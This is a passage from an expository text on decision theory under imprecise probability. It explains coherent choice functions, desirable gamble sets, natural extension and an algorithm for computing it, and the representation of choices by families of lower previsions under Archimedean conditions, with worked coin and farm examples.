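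Alpha follows just as quickly, because whatever was better than u on the short menu is also on the long one. Bradley's diner, who switches from chicken to steak when the fish runs out, cannot be choosing in this way, because rejecting chicken from the shorter menu would mean that steak is better, and steak was on the longer menu too.

Gamma does not follow. It fails whenever K contains a set such as {l, m} but neither {l} nor {m}, as happens for the E-admissible agent with the coin of unknown bias. If K contains a set only when it also contains {u} for some gamble u in that set, K is binary, and a list of desirable gambles determines it. K is binary under maximality but generally not under E-admissibility. For a given credal set, the two rules agree on every menu of two options, and therefore on which gambles are desirable, but they can reject different options from longer menus. Van Camp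 (2018) states in *Choice Functions as a Tool to Model Uncertainty* that each coherent choice function is compatible with exactly one coherent set of desirable gambles, but one such set is usually compatible with many choice functions.

### A list of rival opinions

A set of desirable gambles D is coherent if it satisfies the three principles. Geometrically, D is then a convex cone that contains every positive gamble but not zero. We can think of D as an opinion that fixes, for every gamble, whether it is desirable. An agent with this opinion holds that a set A contains a desirable gamble exactly when A and D have a gamble in common. The collection of all such sets A, written K(D), is always binary.

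De Bock and de Cooman prove in their representation theorem that K is coherent if and only if it is the intersection of the K(D) for some non-empty list of coherent opinions D. A set is then in K when it contains something desirable under each opinion on the list, though not necessarily the same thing for every opinion.

One half is easy to prove, because each K(D) satisfies the five axioms and intersection preserves each of them. The other half is surprising. The axioms involve only sets in which something is desirable, yet any K that satisfies them behaves as if the agent had a list of opinions in mind, regarded one of them as correct, and asserted only what all of them support.

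By the theorem, u stays in C(A) exactly when some D on the list contains none of the gambles v - u with v in A. This has the same form as E-admissibility, "for some opinion, for every rival", and the 2019 paper describes it as a generalised E-admissibility in which an opinion need not be a comparison of expectations. For the coin of unknown bias, the opinion for a probability p strictly between 0 and 1 contains the gambles with a positive expectation at p. Each opinion contains l or m, so {l, m} is in K.

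A simpler list has just two opinions. In *Coherent and Archimedean choice in general Banach spaces* (2020), an agent believes that a coin has two identical sides but doesn't know whether they are heads or tails. If both sides are heads, any gamble that gains on heads is desirable, however much it loses on tails. If both are tails, the reverse holds. A gamble that is desirable either way can't lose on heads or on tails, so it is a positive gamble, which every agent finds desirable anyway. A list of desirable gambles therefore cannot distinguish this agent from one who knows nothing about the coin. Desirable gamble sets can, because this agent holds that at least one of (1, -100) and (-100, 1) is desirable, whereas an agent who thinks the coin might be fair would take neither.

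The opinions are complete only in the sense that each one classifies every gamble as desirable or not. An opinion may still classify neither u nor -u as desirable, which leaves the bet unranked against the status quo. The 2019 paper also shows that, for every non-zero gamble u, every opinion on the list must include u or -u exactly when {u, -u} is always in K. The agent then never keeps the status quo when it can take either side of a bet, even a one-unit bet on a coin known to be fair. De Bock and de Cooman call this a very strong requirement, and few people would accept it as a condition of rationality.

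Different lists can generate the same K. If one opinion contains every gamble in another and more, we can delete the bolder opinion without changing K, because any set that contains a gamble from the more cautious opinion also contains one from the bolder opinion. The theorem singles out the longest list, which contains every opinion compatible with K.

The theorem also implies that if the agent rejects u from a menu, u stays rejected when other rejected options are removed. For any opinion on the list, moving from u to successively better options must end at an option that nothing on the menu beats according to that opinion. The agent keeps that option, since one opinion is enough to keep it. So according to every opinion, some option the agent keeps is better than u, and removing other rejected options doesn't change this. The rule is a form of a condition named after the control theorist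 Mark Aizerman.

All of this concerns finite sets. If the sets may be infinite and K may contain infinitely many of them, we must choose whether K3 combines finitely many sets at a time or infinitely many at once. Campbell-Moore (2024), in *Results about Sets of Desirable Gamble Sets*, explains that lists of opinions generate exactly the collections that satisfy the stronger, infinite version. Campbell-Moore rejects that version, partly because an agent may be unable to reason about infinitely many sets simultaneously, and represents the weaker one by several lists. A set then counts as desirable if, for at least one of the lists, each opinion on that list makes some member of the set desirable. *The logic behind desirable sets of things, and its filter representation* contains a similar result, obtained independently. For the finite menus that the rest of the theory uses, one list is enough.

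### What a few stated rejections imply

An agent typically reports only a few choices, not a full choice function, and it is useful to know what else those choices imply. The natural extension is the smallest coherent K that contains all the stated desirable gamble sets. It exists whenever some coherent collection contains them, because the intersection of coherent collections is coherent. The corresponding choice function rejects an option only if every coherent choice function that respects the agent's statements rejects it.

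The 2018 paper constructs the natural extension by adding the positive gambles, combining sets as in K3, deleting gambles that never gain, and adding larger sets. Campbell-Moore proves that an equivalent rule works, and it is easier to apply by hand. To test whether a set B follows from the stated sets:

1. Pick one gamble from each stated set, as if it were the desirable one.
2. Skip the pick if it is contradictory, meaning that some combination of the picked gambles, with non-negative weights that are not all zero, never gains in any state.
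3. Otherwise, check whether B contains a gamble that the pick makes desirable. These are the positive gambles and every gamble that pays at least as much in each state as some such combination.
4. Go through all the picks. B follows if every pick that is not contradictory makes some gamble in B desirable.

The gamble in step 3 may differ from pick to pick, so the agent can conclude that B contains a desirable gamble without being able to identify which one.

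Take three states and the gambles a = (-1, 0, 1), b = (1, -1, 0) and f = (-1, 1, -1). The gamble a is a bet on the third state against the first, b on the first against the second, and f on the second against the other two. The agent states that at least one of a and b is desirable, and that at least one of a and f is. In terms of choices, the agent has rejected the status quo from a menu that also offered a and b, and from another that also offered a and f.

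The four picks are a with a, a with f, b with a, and b with f. We skip the last because b + f = (0, 0, -1), which never gains and loses in the third state, so b and f cannot both be desirable. In every remaining pick a is desirable, so {a} is in the natural extension, and the agent must reject the status quo when a is the only alternative.

Neither statement alone implies this. An agent who gives the three states probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 accepts "a or b" because b is desirable, with an expectation of 0.2, but declines a, whose expectation is -0.3. An agent with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 accepts "a or f" because f has an expectation of 0.4, but also declines a, whose expectation is -0.1. Each statement alone is compatible with declining a, but for a different reason, and no single opinion can supply both reasons.

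The axioms give the same conclusion with two applications of K3. The first applies it to {a, b} and {a, f}, with weights that return a for the three pairs that include it and b + f for the fourth. This puts {a, (0, 0, -1)} in K. By K2, {(0, 0, 1)} is also in K, because that gamble is positive. The second application combines these two sets, with weights that keep a and add (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0, -1). This puts {a, 0} in K, and K0 removes the zero.

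The reasoning has the same structure as inferring a from "a or b", "a or f", and "not both b and f". Going through the picks amounts to multiplying out the "or" statements into separate cases. A set of desirable gambles is a claim that everything in it is desirable, and a desirable gamble set is a claim that at least one thing in it is. *The logic behind desirable sets of things, and its filter representation* proves that inference with such claims is inference in propositional logic about an unknown coherent opinion.

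The picks also give the list of opinions explicitly when there are finitely many stated sets. Each pick that isn't contradictory generates one opinion, made up of everything the pick makes desirable, and the natural extension is the K that these opinions generate. In the example, a with f and b with a each generate a bolder version of the opinion that a with a generates, so the list reduces to the single opinion based on a.

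If every pick is contradictory, the statements have no coherent extension. This happens here if the agent adds that -a is desirable, because -a contradicts every pick that includes a, and b still contradicts f. Such an agent would have to reject every option on some menu, which is why Van Camp describes statements that can be extended coherently as avoiding complete rejection.

### An algorithm and its cost

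Decadt, De Bock and de Cooman turned a version of this rule into an algorithm, which they illustrate with a tomato farm that does not know whether it will be allowed to deliver a foreign order. Each option is a pair of payoffs, the first if delivery is allowed and the second if it is not. The farm's adviser once rejected (1, -1) and (-2, 1) from a menu that also offered (5, -3) and (3, -2), without deciding between the last two. The adviser also once chose (-4, 8) over (3, 1). The adviser is now ill, so the farm has to choose among (-3, 4), (0, 1) and (4, -3) alone.

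Each earlier rejection gives one desirable gamble set, namely the differences between the options the adviser kept and the one rejected:

- rejecting (1, -1): (4, -2) or (2, -1) is desirable;
- rejecting (-2, 1): (7, -4) or (5, -3) is desirable;
- rejecting (3, 1): (-7, 7) is desirable.

The differences involve only the options the adviser kept. This loses nothing, because under each opinion some kept option is better than any given rejected one. For an agent with a single probability p of delivery, these statements all hold exactly when p lies between 4/11 and 1/2.

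The third statement already determines the new choice. Moving from (4, -3) to (-3, 4) means accepting (-7, 7), which is desirable. Moving from (0, 1) to (-3, 4) means accepting (-3, 3), which is 3/7 of the same gamble. The farm should therefore choose (-3, 4).

The algorithm tests each option u on the new menu by forming the set S of differences between the other options and u. If S contains a positive gamble, the algorithm rejects u. Otherwise, for each pick from the stated sets, it looks for a gamble s, either in S or equal to zero, such that some combination of the picked gambles is at most s in every state. If s = 0 works, the pick is contradictory. The algorithm rejects u if every pick has such an s and keeps u otherwise.

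For a given pick and a given s, finding the weights is a linear feasibility problem, as is testing for E-admissibility. The requirement that the weights are not all zero is a strict inequality, which standard software handles badly. Decadt and colleagues avoid it by multiplying s by an extra variable that must be at least 1 and requiring the other weights to add up to at least 1. We can scale up any solution to meet these bounds, so the new problem has a solution exactly when the original does.

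The amount of computation depends on the number of picks, which is the product of the sizes of the stated sets. Ten sets of three gambles give 59,049 picks, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Each pick may need one linear problem for every gamble in S and one more for zero. Because the number of picks grows exponentially with the number of statements, it helps to simplify the statements first. A gamble can be removed if some multiple of another gamble in its set is at least as good in every state, and a whole set can be removed if the remaining sets imply it.

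The farm's three statements give four picks. In the first set, (4, -2) can be deleted because it is twice (2, -1). In the second, (5, -3) can be deleted because 5/7 of (7, -4) is at least as good. The first statement is then redundant, because (7, -4) implies (2, -1). Only {(7, -4)} and {(-7, 7)} remain, with a single pick. Decadt and colleagues also describe a snooker expert who chose from three menus of bets on a two-match contest. The choices gave eight desirable gamble sets, which reduced to two, and these were enough to reject seven of ten new bets. With two states, any desirable gamble set reduces to at most two gambles, but there is no such limit in general. The paper has no timing experiments, so it doesn't show how well these simplifications limit exponential growth in realistic problems.

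### Options that cannot be subtracted, and models that overlap

The construction depends on subtracting one option from another, which can't be done with cities, candidates or meals. De Bock (2020), in *Choice functions based on sets of strict partial orders*, characterised choice functions that come from a set of strict partial orders, without requiring options to be gambles. Blackwell (2025), in *Coherent Rejection Functions for Arbitrary Things*, looks for the counterpart of desirability in that setting, assuming only a strict partial order that respects some fixed background order.

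Blackwell first treats the comparison "x is better than y" as a single object, the ordered pair of x and y. Desirable sets of such pairs have straightforward coherence axioms, but they can express more than rejections can. Rejecting u means claiming that one of several options is better than u, so every comparison in the claim has the same loser. A set of pairs can also express the claim that x is better than y or z is better than w, and for arbitrary objects no single rejection corresponds to this claim. For gambles one does, because the claim means that x - y or z - w is desirable, and hence that the agent rejects the status quo when these two gambles are the alternatives. Blackwell therefore gives separate axioms for "set preferences", which match rejection functions almost exactly.

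A different 2025 result concerns several agents or experts who each cover part of a problem, as when one has views about rainfall and harvests and another about harvests and prices. Dąbrowska, Van Camp and Quaeghebeur (2025), in *The marginal problem for sets of desirable gamble sets*, ask when such partial models, each a K for its own group of variables, can all come from one joint model. Every two models must be compatible, but that is not always enough. Suppose coins X and Y always land alike in one model, Y and Z always land alike in another, and X and Z always land differently in a third. If the coins are also fair in each model, any two of the models are compatible, but no joint model includes all three.

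Dąbrowska and colleagues prove that compatibility in pairs is enough when each K has a finite representation and the groups of variables have the running intersection property. The groups have this property if they can be ordered so that the variables each group shares with earlier groups all belong to one of those earlier groups. The pairs (rainfall, harvests), (harvests, prices) and (prices, wages) have it. The three pairs of coins do not, because whichever pair comes last shares one coin with each of the other two pairs, and neither of those contains both of its coins.

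## How a family of lower previsions generates a choice function

In De Bock and de Cooman's representation theorem, the opinions on the agent's list can be any coherent sets of desirable gambles. De Bock uses a simpler kind of opinion, given by a coherent lower prevision L. A gamble u is desirable under L exactly when L(u) is above zero, so that the agent would pay some positive price for it. The opinion also determines L, because L(u) is the supremum of the constants we can subtract from u while keeping it desirable. A family of lower previsions is a list of such opinions, with one member, several or infinitely many.

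### The rule

For a family F and a finite menu A, De Bock's rule keeps an option u in A if:

- for some L in F, for every other option v in A, L(v - u) ≤ 0.

We can say that v beats u under L when L(v - u) is positive. The rule therefore keeps an option if there is a member under which nothing on the menu beats it. We can find the choice set in four steps:

1. Pick a member L and compute L(v - u) for every pair of options, in both orders.
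2. Strike out every option that some other option beats under L.
3. Go back to the full menu and do the same for each of the other members.
4. Return every option that survived under at least one member.

De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, write the choice set as the union of the sets of options that each lower prevision in the family keeps. The rule rejects an option only if, under every lower prevision in the family, some other option beats it. That other option may differ from one lower prevision to the next.

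The choice set is never empty. Superadditivity implies that if w beats v and v beats u, then w beats u, so Decadt and colleagues' proof that an agent never rejects a whole menu applies to each member of the family.

The rule evaluates the difference v - u instead of comparing L(v) with L(u). Suppose the family has one member, the lower prevision obtained by letting the probability p of the first state range from 0.3 to 0.6. The gamble (-5, 10) has a lower prevision of 1, reached at p = 0.6, and (10, -5) has a lower prevision of -0.5, reached at p = 0.3, so Γ-maximin rejects (10, -5). Their difference, (-15, 15), has expectation 15 - 30p, which is -3 at p = 0.6, so (-5, 10) does not beat (10, -5) under this rule. Taking the difference applies the same probability to both options.

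An option survives against a rival if the lower prevision of the rival minus the option is exactly zero. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, (1, 0) has a lower prevision of 0, so it does not beat the status quo, even though it never pays less and sometimes pays more. The rule follows the narrower version of the principle about positive gambles. De Bock and de Cooman leave the removal of dominated options to a separate step.

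### Two extreme cases

If every member of the family is a linear prevision, the rule is E-admissibility. A linear prevision P satisfies P(v - u) = P(v) - P(u), so u is unbeaten under P exactly when no option has a higher expectation. The union over the members therefore contains every option that has the highest expectation under at least one member.

If the family has only one member, the rule is maximality for that member's closed credal set, because L(v - u) is positive exactly when v has a higher expectation than u under every probability in the set.

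The same probabilities can therefore generate either rule. For the coin of unknown bias, the options are l = (10, -5), m = (-5, 10) and the status quo n. With a single member for the whole interval from 0 to 1, l and m both have a lower prevision of -5, so neither beats n, and the rule keeps all three options. With a separate linear member for each probability p in the interval, either l or m beats n under every member, and the rule returns l and m. De Bock and de Cooman warn against confusing these two uses of a set of probabilities. Walley uses the whole set to represent one list of preferences, while Levi treats each probability as an opinion.

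Jansen and Rodemann's intermediate rule also comes from a family of lower previsions. Each member gives the smallest expectation over a finite group of probabilities in the credal set, no two of which are more than ε apart, and every such group supplies a member. An option u is unbeaten under a member exactly when, for each rival, some probability in the group gives u at least as high an expectation. For the coin of unknown bias, the member for the group p = 1/3 and p = 2/3 gives both l and m a lower prevision of 0, so it keeps n.

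No family generates interval dominance or Γ-maximin, since neither rule fits the reading of a rejection as a strict preference.

### Maximality for a credal set that is not closed

If an agent has seen a coin land heads once and knows nothing else about the probability p of heads, the agent's credal set contains every p with 0 < p ≤ 1. This set is not closed because it excludes the boundary point 0. Maximality rejects the status quo when the alternative is (1, 0), because its expectation is p, which is positive for every p in the set.

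No single lower prevision L generates all the choices that maximality gives here. To reject the status quo in favour of (1, 0), L must assign (1, 0) a positive value q. Subtracting the constant q/2 gives the gamble (1 - q/2, -q/2), whose lower prevision is q/2. Since this is positive, L would also reject the status quo in favour of the new gamble. But the new gamble's expectation is p - q/2, which is negative when p is below q/2, so maximality keeps the status quo.

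Unlike a single lower prevision, a family can reject the status quo in favour of a gamble but keep it when any positive amount, however small, is subtracted from that gamble. For each δ above 0 and up to 1, let one member be the smallest expectation when the probability of the first state ranges from δ to 1, inclusive. Every member gives (1, 0) the value δ, which is positive, so the rule rejects the status quo when (1, 0) is the alternative. Subtracting 0.01 gives (0.99, -0.01), which has the value δ - 0.01. This is not positive for members with δ at or below 0.01, so the rule keeps the status quo, as maximality does.

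The two rules agree on every finite menu. Suppose maximality keeps u. Then for each rival v, u has at least as high an expectation as v under some probability above 0. There are finitely many rivals, so we can let δ be the smallest of these probabilities. The interval from δ to 1 contains all of them, so nothing beats u under the corresponding member. Conversely, if nothing beats u under some member, then for each rival the member's interval contains a probability under which u has at least as high an expectation. That probability is also in the credal set, so maximality keeps u.

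The argument fails for infinite menus. Let the menu contain the status quo and the gambles (1 - 1/k, -1/k) for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., which have expectations p - 1/k. Maximality keeps the status quo, because the kth gamble has an expectation of 0 at p = 1/k. But for any δ > 0, the member for the interval from δ to 1 gives a positive value to every gamble with 1/k below δ. Every member therefore rejects the status quo, and so does the family. This happens because the probabilities 1/k get arbitrarily close to 0, so no interval that starts above 0 contains all of them.

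De Bock proves the general result in the same way. For any credal set, closed or not, each finite group of probabilities in the set defines a member of the family, which gives the smallest expectation over that group. If an option has k rivals on a menu, at most k probabilities are needed to keep it from being rejected, and some member takes its minimum over exactly those probabilities.

### A family that follows neither rule

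Suppose an agent knows that a coin is bent and that its probability p of landing heads is at least 0.1 away from one half, but does not know in which direction. We can represent this with a family of two lower previsions. The tails member assigns each gamble its smallest expectation for p from 0 to 0.4, and the heads member does the same for p from 0.6 to 1.

Let the menu contain the status quo, written 0, and the two sides of an even bet, a = (-1, 1) and b = (1, -1). The expectation of a is 1 - 2p, which is lowest at p = 0.4 for the tails member and at p = 1 for the heads member. This gives lower previsions of 0.2 and -1. The other values follow in the same way:

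| Option | Rival | Rival minus option | Tails member | Heads member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | (-1, 1) | 0.2 | -1 |
| 0 | b | (1, -1) | -1 | 0.2 |
| a | 0 | (1, -1) | -1 | 0.2 |
| a | b | (2, -2) | -2 | 0.4 |
| b | 0 | (-1, 1) | 0.2 | -1 |
| b | a | (-2, 2) | 0.4 | -2 |

An option survives under a member if neither of its rows has a positive number in that member's column. Only a survives under the tails member and only b under the heads member, so the rule returns a and b and rejects the status quo.

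If the menu contains only 0 and a, the rule keeps the status quo because a has a lower prevision of -1 under the heads member. If it contains only 0 and b, the rule keeps the status quo because of the tails member. The rule rejects the status quo when the two menus are combined, which violates gamma. Maximality always satisfies gamma, so it cannot make these choices for any credal set.

Now let the menu contain c = (4, -1), d = (-3, 1) and the status quo. The expectation of c is 5p - 1 and that of d is 1 - 4p.

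| Option | Rival | Rival minus option | Tails member | Heads member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c | (4, -1) | -1 | 2 |
| 0 | d | (-3, 1) | -0.6 | -3 |
| c | 0 | (-4, 1) | -1 | -4 |
| c | d | (-7, 2) | -1.6 | -7 |
| d | 0 | (3, -1) | -1 | 1.4 |
| d | c | (7, -2) | -2 | 3.4 |

Every number in the tails column is negative, so all three options survive under that member. Only c survives under the heads member. The rule returns all three.

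E-admissibility cannot do this for any credal set. The status quo is at least as good as c only if p is at most 0.2, and at least as good as d only if p is at least 0.25. No probability meets both conditions, so E-admissibility always rejects the status quo from this menu.

For the credal set that combines the two intervals, E-admissibility rejects the status quo from both menus, and maximality keeps it in both. The family matches E-admissibility on the menu with a and b, and maximality on the menu with c and d.

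A family's choice set always lies between the sets chosen by E-admissibility and maximality, if we apply both rules to all the probabilities in the members' closed credal sets. If an option u is best under one of these probabilities, nothing beats u under any member whose credal set contains that probability. If nothing beats u under some member, then for each rival, that member's credal set contains a probability under which u is at least as good, so u is maximal. De Bock and de Cooman noted in 2019 that, apart from E-admissibility and maximality, choice functions of this kind had received little to no attention.

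### What such a family says about beliefs

Each member of the family represents a cautious state of opinion that ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. The family as a whole represents an agent who holds that one of these states is right but does not say which. In the example, the agent holds that p is either at most 0.4, so that the coin favours tails, or at least 0.6, so that it favours heads.

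A single lower prevision cannot express this. If we pool everything that is desirable under either member, a and b are both desirable, but they sum to zero, which is a contradiction. If we keep only what is desirable under both members, we get the smallest expectation over all p from 0 to 1, because the two intervals together contain both end points. Only gambles that gain on both heads and tails are then desirable, so on menus of two options an agent who knows that the coin is badly bent chooses exactly like someone who knows nothing about it. *Coherent and Archimedean choice in general Banach spaces* finds the same two failures for the coin with two identical sides.

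The two kinds of uncertainty in a family affect choice differently. An agent who is unsure which member is right still rejects the status quo when a and b are available, because a or b beats it under each member. When the alternatives are c and d, uncertainty within the tails member keeps the status quo permissible. Under that member the agent would pay for neither, since c has an expectation of -1 at p = 0 and d has an expectation of -0.6 at p = 0.4.

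A follower of Levi will object that the agent should reject the status quo here too, since c or d has an expectation of at least 1/9 whatever p is. As in the dispute over gamma, the objection is sound if the agent regards each p as an opinion in its own right, and the family should then consist of linear members. But the agent may instead have two advisers and trust that one of them is right, without knowing which. Each adviser quotes only the highest price worth paying for each gamble, and the two sets of quotes match the two members of the family. The tails adviser would not pay to exchange the status quo for c or for d, so the agent has no advice that rules out the status quo.

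The status quo loses this protection if the agent can randomise. Taking c with probability 4/9 and d with probability 5/9 has an expected payoff of 1/9 whether the coin lands heads or tails. If we add this mixture, (1/9, 1/9), to the menu, it beats the status quo under both members of the family, and the rule rejects the status quo. An agent who can always randomise privately therefore has little reason to keep the status quo just because the menu omits the mixture. The mixing condition, which separates E-admissibility from the general rule, excludes choices that depend on such an omission.

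### Different families, same choices

We call one lower prevision bolder than another if it gives every gamble at least as high a value and some gamble a higher one. For a coin, the bolder one has a smaller interval of probabilities, which lies inside the other's. Adding a member to a family never changes the choice function if the new member is bolder than an existing one. For example, we could add a member for p from 0.1 to 0.3 to the bent-coin family, or a linear member for p = 0.2, and every choice set would stay the same.

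Adding a lower prevision L to a finite family changes some choice unless L is equal to or bolder than one of the members. Suppose it is neither. Then for each member there is a gamble that the member values more highly than L does. Subtracting a suitable constant from that gamble makes its value positive under the member and at most zero under L. Take a menu that contains the status quo and one such gamble for each member. The family rejects the status quo from this menu, because under each member some gamble beats it. Nothing beats it under L, so the family would no longer reject the status quo if L were added.

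The menu of 0, a and b shows this for the bent coin. At p = 0.5 all three options have an expectation of 0, so a linear member for p = 0.5 would keep the status quo, which the family rejects. The same is true of any member whose interval includes 0.5. We can add to this family exactly the lower previsions for closed intervals, or single points, within one of the two original intervals.

De Bock proves that every choice function generated by a family has a largest family that generates it. This largest family contains every coherent lower prevision that rejects all the options the choice function rejects. Adding these lower previsions to a generating family cannot enlarge any choice set, and every family that generates the choice function is a subset of the largest one. For the bent coin, the largest family consists of the two original members and all the lower previsions bolder than at least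 one of them.

There is not always a smallest family that generates the same choices. We find the smallest version of a finite family by deleting every member that is bolder than another. The family for p above 0, however, has one member for each interval from δ to 1, where δ > 0. A member with a smaller δ is more cautious, so we can delete any member, or even all except those for δ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, without changing any choice. We cannot delete them all, and no member is the most cautious, so this family has no smallest version. The interval from 0 to 1 would be more cautious than any member, but it does not belong to the family because (1, 0) no longer beats the status quo under it.

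With finitely many states, only one family of lower previsions generates the choices made by E-admissibility. De Bock shows that if a family contains only linear members, so does the largest family that generates the same choices. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld show that different sets of linear members give different choices on some menu. For a coin, we can test whether the family contains the linear member for p = q by offering the status quo together with (1 - q, -q) and (q - 1, q). These have expectations p - q and q - p, so the status quo is best only at p = q, and E-admissibility keeps the status quo exactly when the family contains that member.

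An agent's choices can therefore show that a finite family has two cautious members and identify them, but they cannot show whether the agent also holds a bolder opinion within one of them, such as that p is exactly 0.2.

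## The continuity condition and the representation theorem

Every choice function that a family of lower previsions generates is coherent, but some coherent choice functions come from no family. Suppose an agent regards a coin as exactly fair and prefers to win on heads when expectations tie. The agent then finds (1, -1) desirable, along with every gamble that has a positive expectation at p = 0.5, such as (-1, 1.01). These preferences obey the principles of desirability, yet no lower prevision L fits them. Fitting them would require L(1, -1) = q for some q > 0. L(-1, 1 + q) would also have to be positive, because that gamble has an expectation of q/2. By superadditivity, L would then give the sum of the two gambles, (0, q), a value above q, which is impossible because (0, q) never pays more than q. Every member of a family would have to fit all these preferences, so no family generates the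 agent's choices.

The agent likes (1, -1) but would not pay any positive price for it. To single out the choice functions that come from families of lower previsions, we need a continuity condition that excludes such preferences. Conditions of this kind are called "Archimedean", after the property of the real numbers that enough copies of any positive amount exceed any other amount.

### Strict desirability

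De Bock starts from strict desirability. A gamble u is strictly desirable if u - ε is desirable for some constant ε above 0. The three principles of desirability carry over, with the narrower version of the one about positive gambles. The fourth principle is that if u is strictly desirable, then so is u - ε for some ε above 0. For example, if u - 0.1 is desirable, then u - 0.05 is strictly desirable, because subtracting another 0.05 gives u - 0.1.

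The fourth principle makes coherent sets of strictly desirable gambles correspond one to one to coherent lower previsions. Given such a set D, let L(u) be, as before, the supremum of the prices μ for which u - μ is in D. L is superadditive because if u - μ and v - ν are in D, then so is their sum, u + v - (μ + ν). We can also recover D from L, since D contains exactly the gambles u for which L(u) is positive. If u is in D, then so is u - ε for some positive ε, so L(u) is at least ε. Conversely, if L(u) is positive, then u - μ is in D for some positive μ, and adding the sure gain μ shows that u is in D too.

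Without the fourth principle, agents with different opinions can have the same lower prevision. The gamble (7, -3) has expectation 10p - 3, which is 0 at p = 0.3 and positive above it. An agent who holds that p lies strictly between 0.3 and 0.6 finds this gamble desirable, but an agent who also allows p = 0.3 does not. Both have the same lower prevision, which gives the gamble the value 0.

### A fixed cost for every set

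We can carry the fourth principle over from single gambles to desirable gamble sets. Suppose K contains A, which now means that A contains a strictly desirable gamble u. Then u - ε is strictly desirable for some ε above 0, so the set A - ε, obtained by subtracting ε from every gamble in A, also contains a strictly desirable gamble. It seems to follow that A - ε should be in K. De Bock calls K strongly Archimedean if it is coherent and, for every A in K, also contains A - ε for some ε above 0. De Bock and de Cooman called this condition "Archimedeanity" in their 2019 paper.

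By the representation theorem, K is strongly Archimedean if and only if some non-empty closed family of lower previsions generates it. A family is closed if it contains every coherent lower prevision that its members approximate arbitrarily closely on each finite list of gambles. All finite families are closed.

Closed families meet the condition because they are compact. If a set A is in K, the highest value that each member assigns to any gamble in A is positive. On a closed family, these highest values have a minimum, so any cost below that minimum works for all members at once. If the family is not closed, the highest values can get arbitrarily close to 0, and then no single cost works.

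### A coin with an unknown bias

De Bock objects to the strong condition with the example of an agent who believes only that a coin is unfair, so that p is not 0.5. We can represent this agent by a family with one linear member for every p other than 0.5. The two sides of an even bet, (-1, 1) and (1, -1), have expectations 1 - 2p and 2p - 1. One of these is positive whenever p is not 0.5, so the set {(-1, 1), (1, -1)} is desirable.

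Subtracting any fixed cost from both gambles can leave neither desirable. With a cost of 0.02, they become (-1.02, 0.98) and (0.98, -1.02). At p = 0.505 their expectations are -0.03 and -0.01, so the agent has no grounds for calling either desirable. The same happens with any other cost ε when p is within ε/2 of 0.5. The agent therefore rejects the status quo when both sides of the bet are free, but keeps it when both carry the same cost, however small.

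The bent coin of the previous section, whose p is at least 0.1 away from 0.5, does not cause this problem, because one side of the bet always has an expectation of at least 0.2 and any fee below 0.2 is therefore acceptable. Strong Archimedeanity thus forces an agent who believes a coin is biased to name a minimum bias. Closing the family does not help, because it adds the member for p = 0.5, and the agent then no longer believes the coin is unfair.

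A minimum bias of, say, one in a billion would make no practical difference to a single decision about a coin. But the theorem is meant to cover every set of probabilities, and strong Archimedeanity would exclude many ordinary ones, such as the credal set of an agent who has seen a coin land heads once and concludes only that p is above 0. Pooling also does not preserve strong Archimedeanity. Each single probability generates a strongly Archimedean K, but the sets on which all probabilities other than 0.5 agree form a K that is not.

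### Costs that the agent need not know

The argument for the strong condition contains a mistake. An agent who holds that A contains a strictly desirable gamble must believe that some cost can be subtracted. It does not follow that there is a particular cost that the agent believes can be subtracted. For example, the agent with the unfair coin believes that a small enough fee exists, but how small it has to be depends on the unknown bias.

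De Bock therefore asks what the agent can conclude without knowing the costs:

1. Assign a positive cost to each set in K. The costs may differ from set to set.
2. Subtract from every gamble in each set the cost assigned to that set.
3. Work out the natural extension of the reduced sets, which contains everything that follows from them by the coherence axioms.
4. Do this for every possible assignment of costs, and note which sets follow under all of them.

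One assignment must be right, though the agent may not know which. If a set follows under every assignment, it follows under the right one, so the agent should accept it. K is Archimedean if it is coherent and contains every set that follows under all assignments.

The unfair coin passes this test. Strong Archimedeanity might have forced the reduced set {(-1.02, 0.98), (0.98, -1.02)} on the agent. This set is the even bet with a fee of 0.02. To show that it need not be in K, we only have to find one assignment of amounts to subtract under which it does not follow. Suppose we subtract from the gambles in each set in K half the highest expectation that any of them has at p = 0.505, which is 0.005 for the even bet. Every set then still contains a gamble with a positive expectation at p = 0.505, and so does every set that follows from these by coherence. Both gambles in the reduced set have negative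 expectations there, so it does not follow.

The agent who favours heads on a fair coin fails the test. Subtracting any cost ε > 0 from (1, -1) leaves (1 - ε, -1 - ε). The agent also finds (-1, 1 + ε) desirable, since its expectation is ε/2. These two gambles add up to (-ε, 0), and subtracting the cost of (-1, 1 + ε) as well makes the total negative whichever way the coin lands. Every assignment of costs is therefore contradictory. By convention everything follows from a contradiction, so K would have to contain {0}, which K1 forbids.

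The Archimedean condition also affects agents who take this opinion seriously without holding it. Suppose an agent is unsure whether to favour heads on a fair coin or to hold that p is 0.3. Costs that fit p = 0.3 cause no contradiction, but no costs fit the first opinion, so the condition obliges the agent to accept everything that p = 0.3 supports, as if the first opinion had been refuted.

### The theorem and its proof

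De Bock calls a choice function Archimedean if it is translation invariant and its K is Archimedean. By the representation theorem, a choice function is Archimedean if and only if some non-empty family of coherent lower previsions generates it. The family need not be closed.

The proof first replaces the choice function with K, which is possible because each determines the other under translation invariance. The remaining step is to show that K is Archimedean exactly when a family of lower previsions generates it.

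Suppose K is Archimedean, and take any set A outside it. We look for a lower prevision that gives every set in K a gamble of positive value but gives no gamble in A a positive value:

- Because A is not in K, there is an assignment of costs under which A does not follow from the reduced sets.
- By the representation theorem for coherent K, there is then a coherent opinion D that contains a gamble from every reduced set and none from A.
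- Let L(u) be the supremum of the costs μ for which u - μ is in D.
- If L gave some u in A a positive value, then u - μ would be in D for some positive μ, and so would u, which contradicts the choice of D.
- Each set B in K, with cost ε, contains some u for which u - ε is in D. L(u) is then at least ε and hence positive.

The last of these steps depends on the costs, because without them we would know only that u is in D, and L(u) could be 0. Repeating these steps for every set outside K gives a family that generates exactly K. The family is not empty, because {0} is always outside K.

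For the converse, suppose a family generates K, and let A be a set that follows under every assignment of costs. Take any L in the family, and let the cost of each set in K be half the highest value that L gives to any of its gambles. Every reduced set then contains a gamble to which L gives a positive value. Coherence preserves this property, so A also contains such a gamble. This holds for every L in the family, so A is in K. The unfair coin at p = 0.505 was an example of this construction.

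### What the condition asks of an agent

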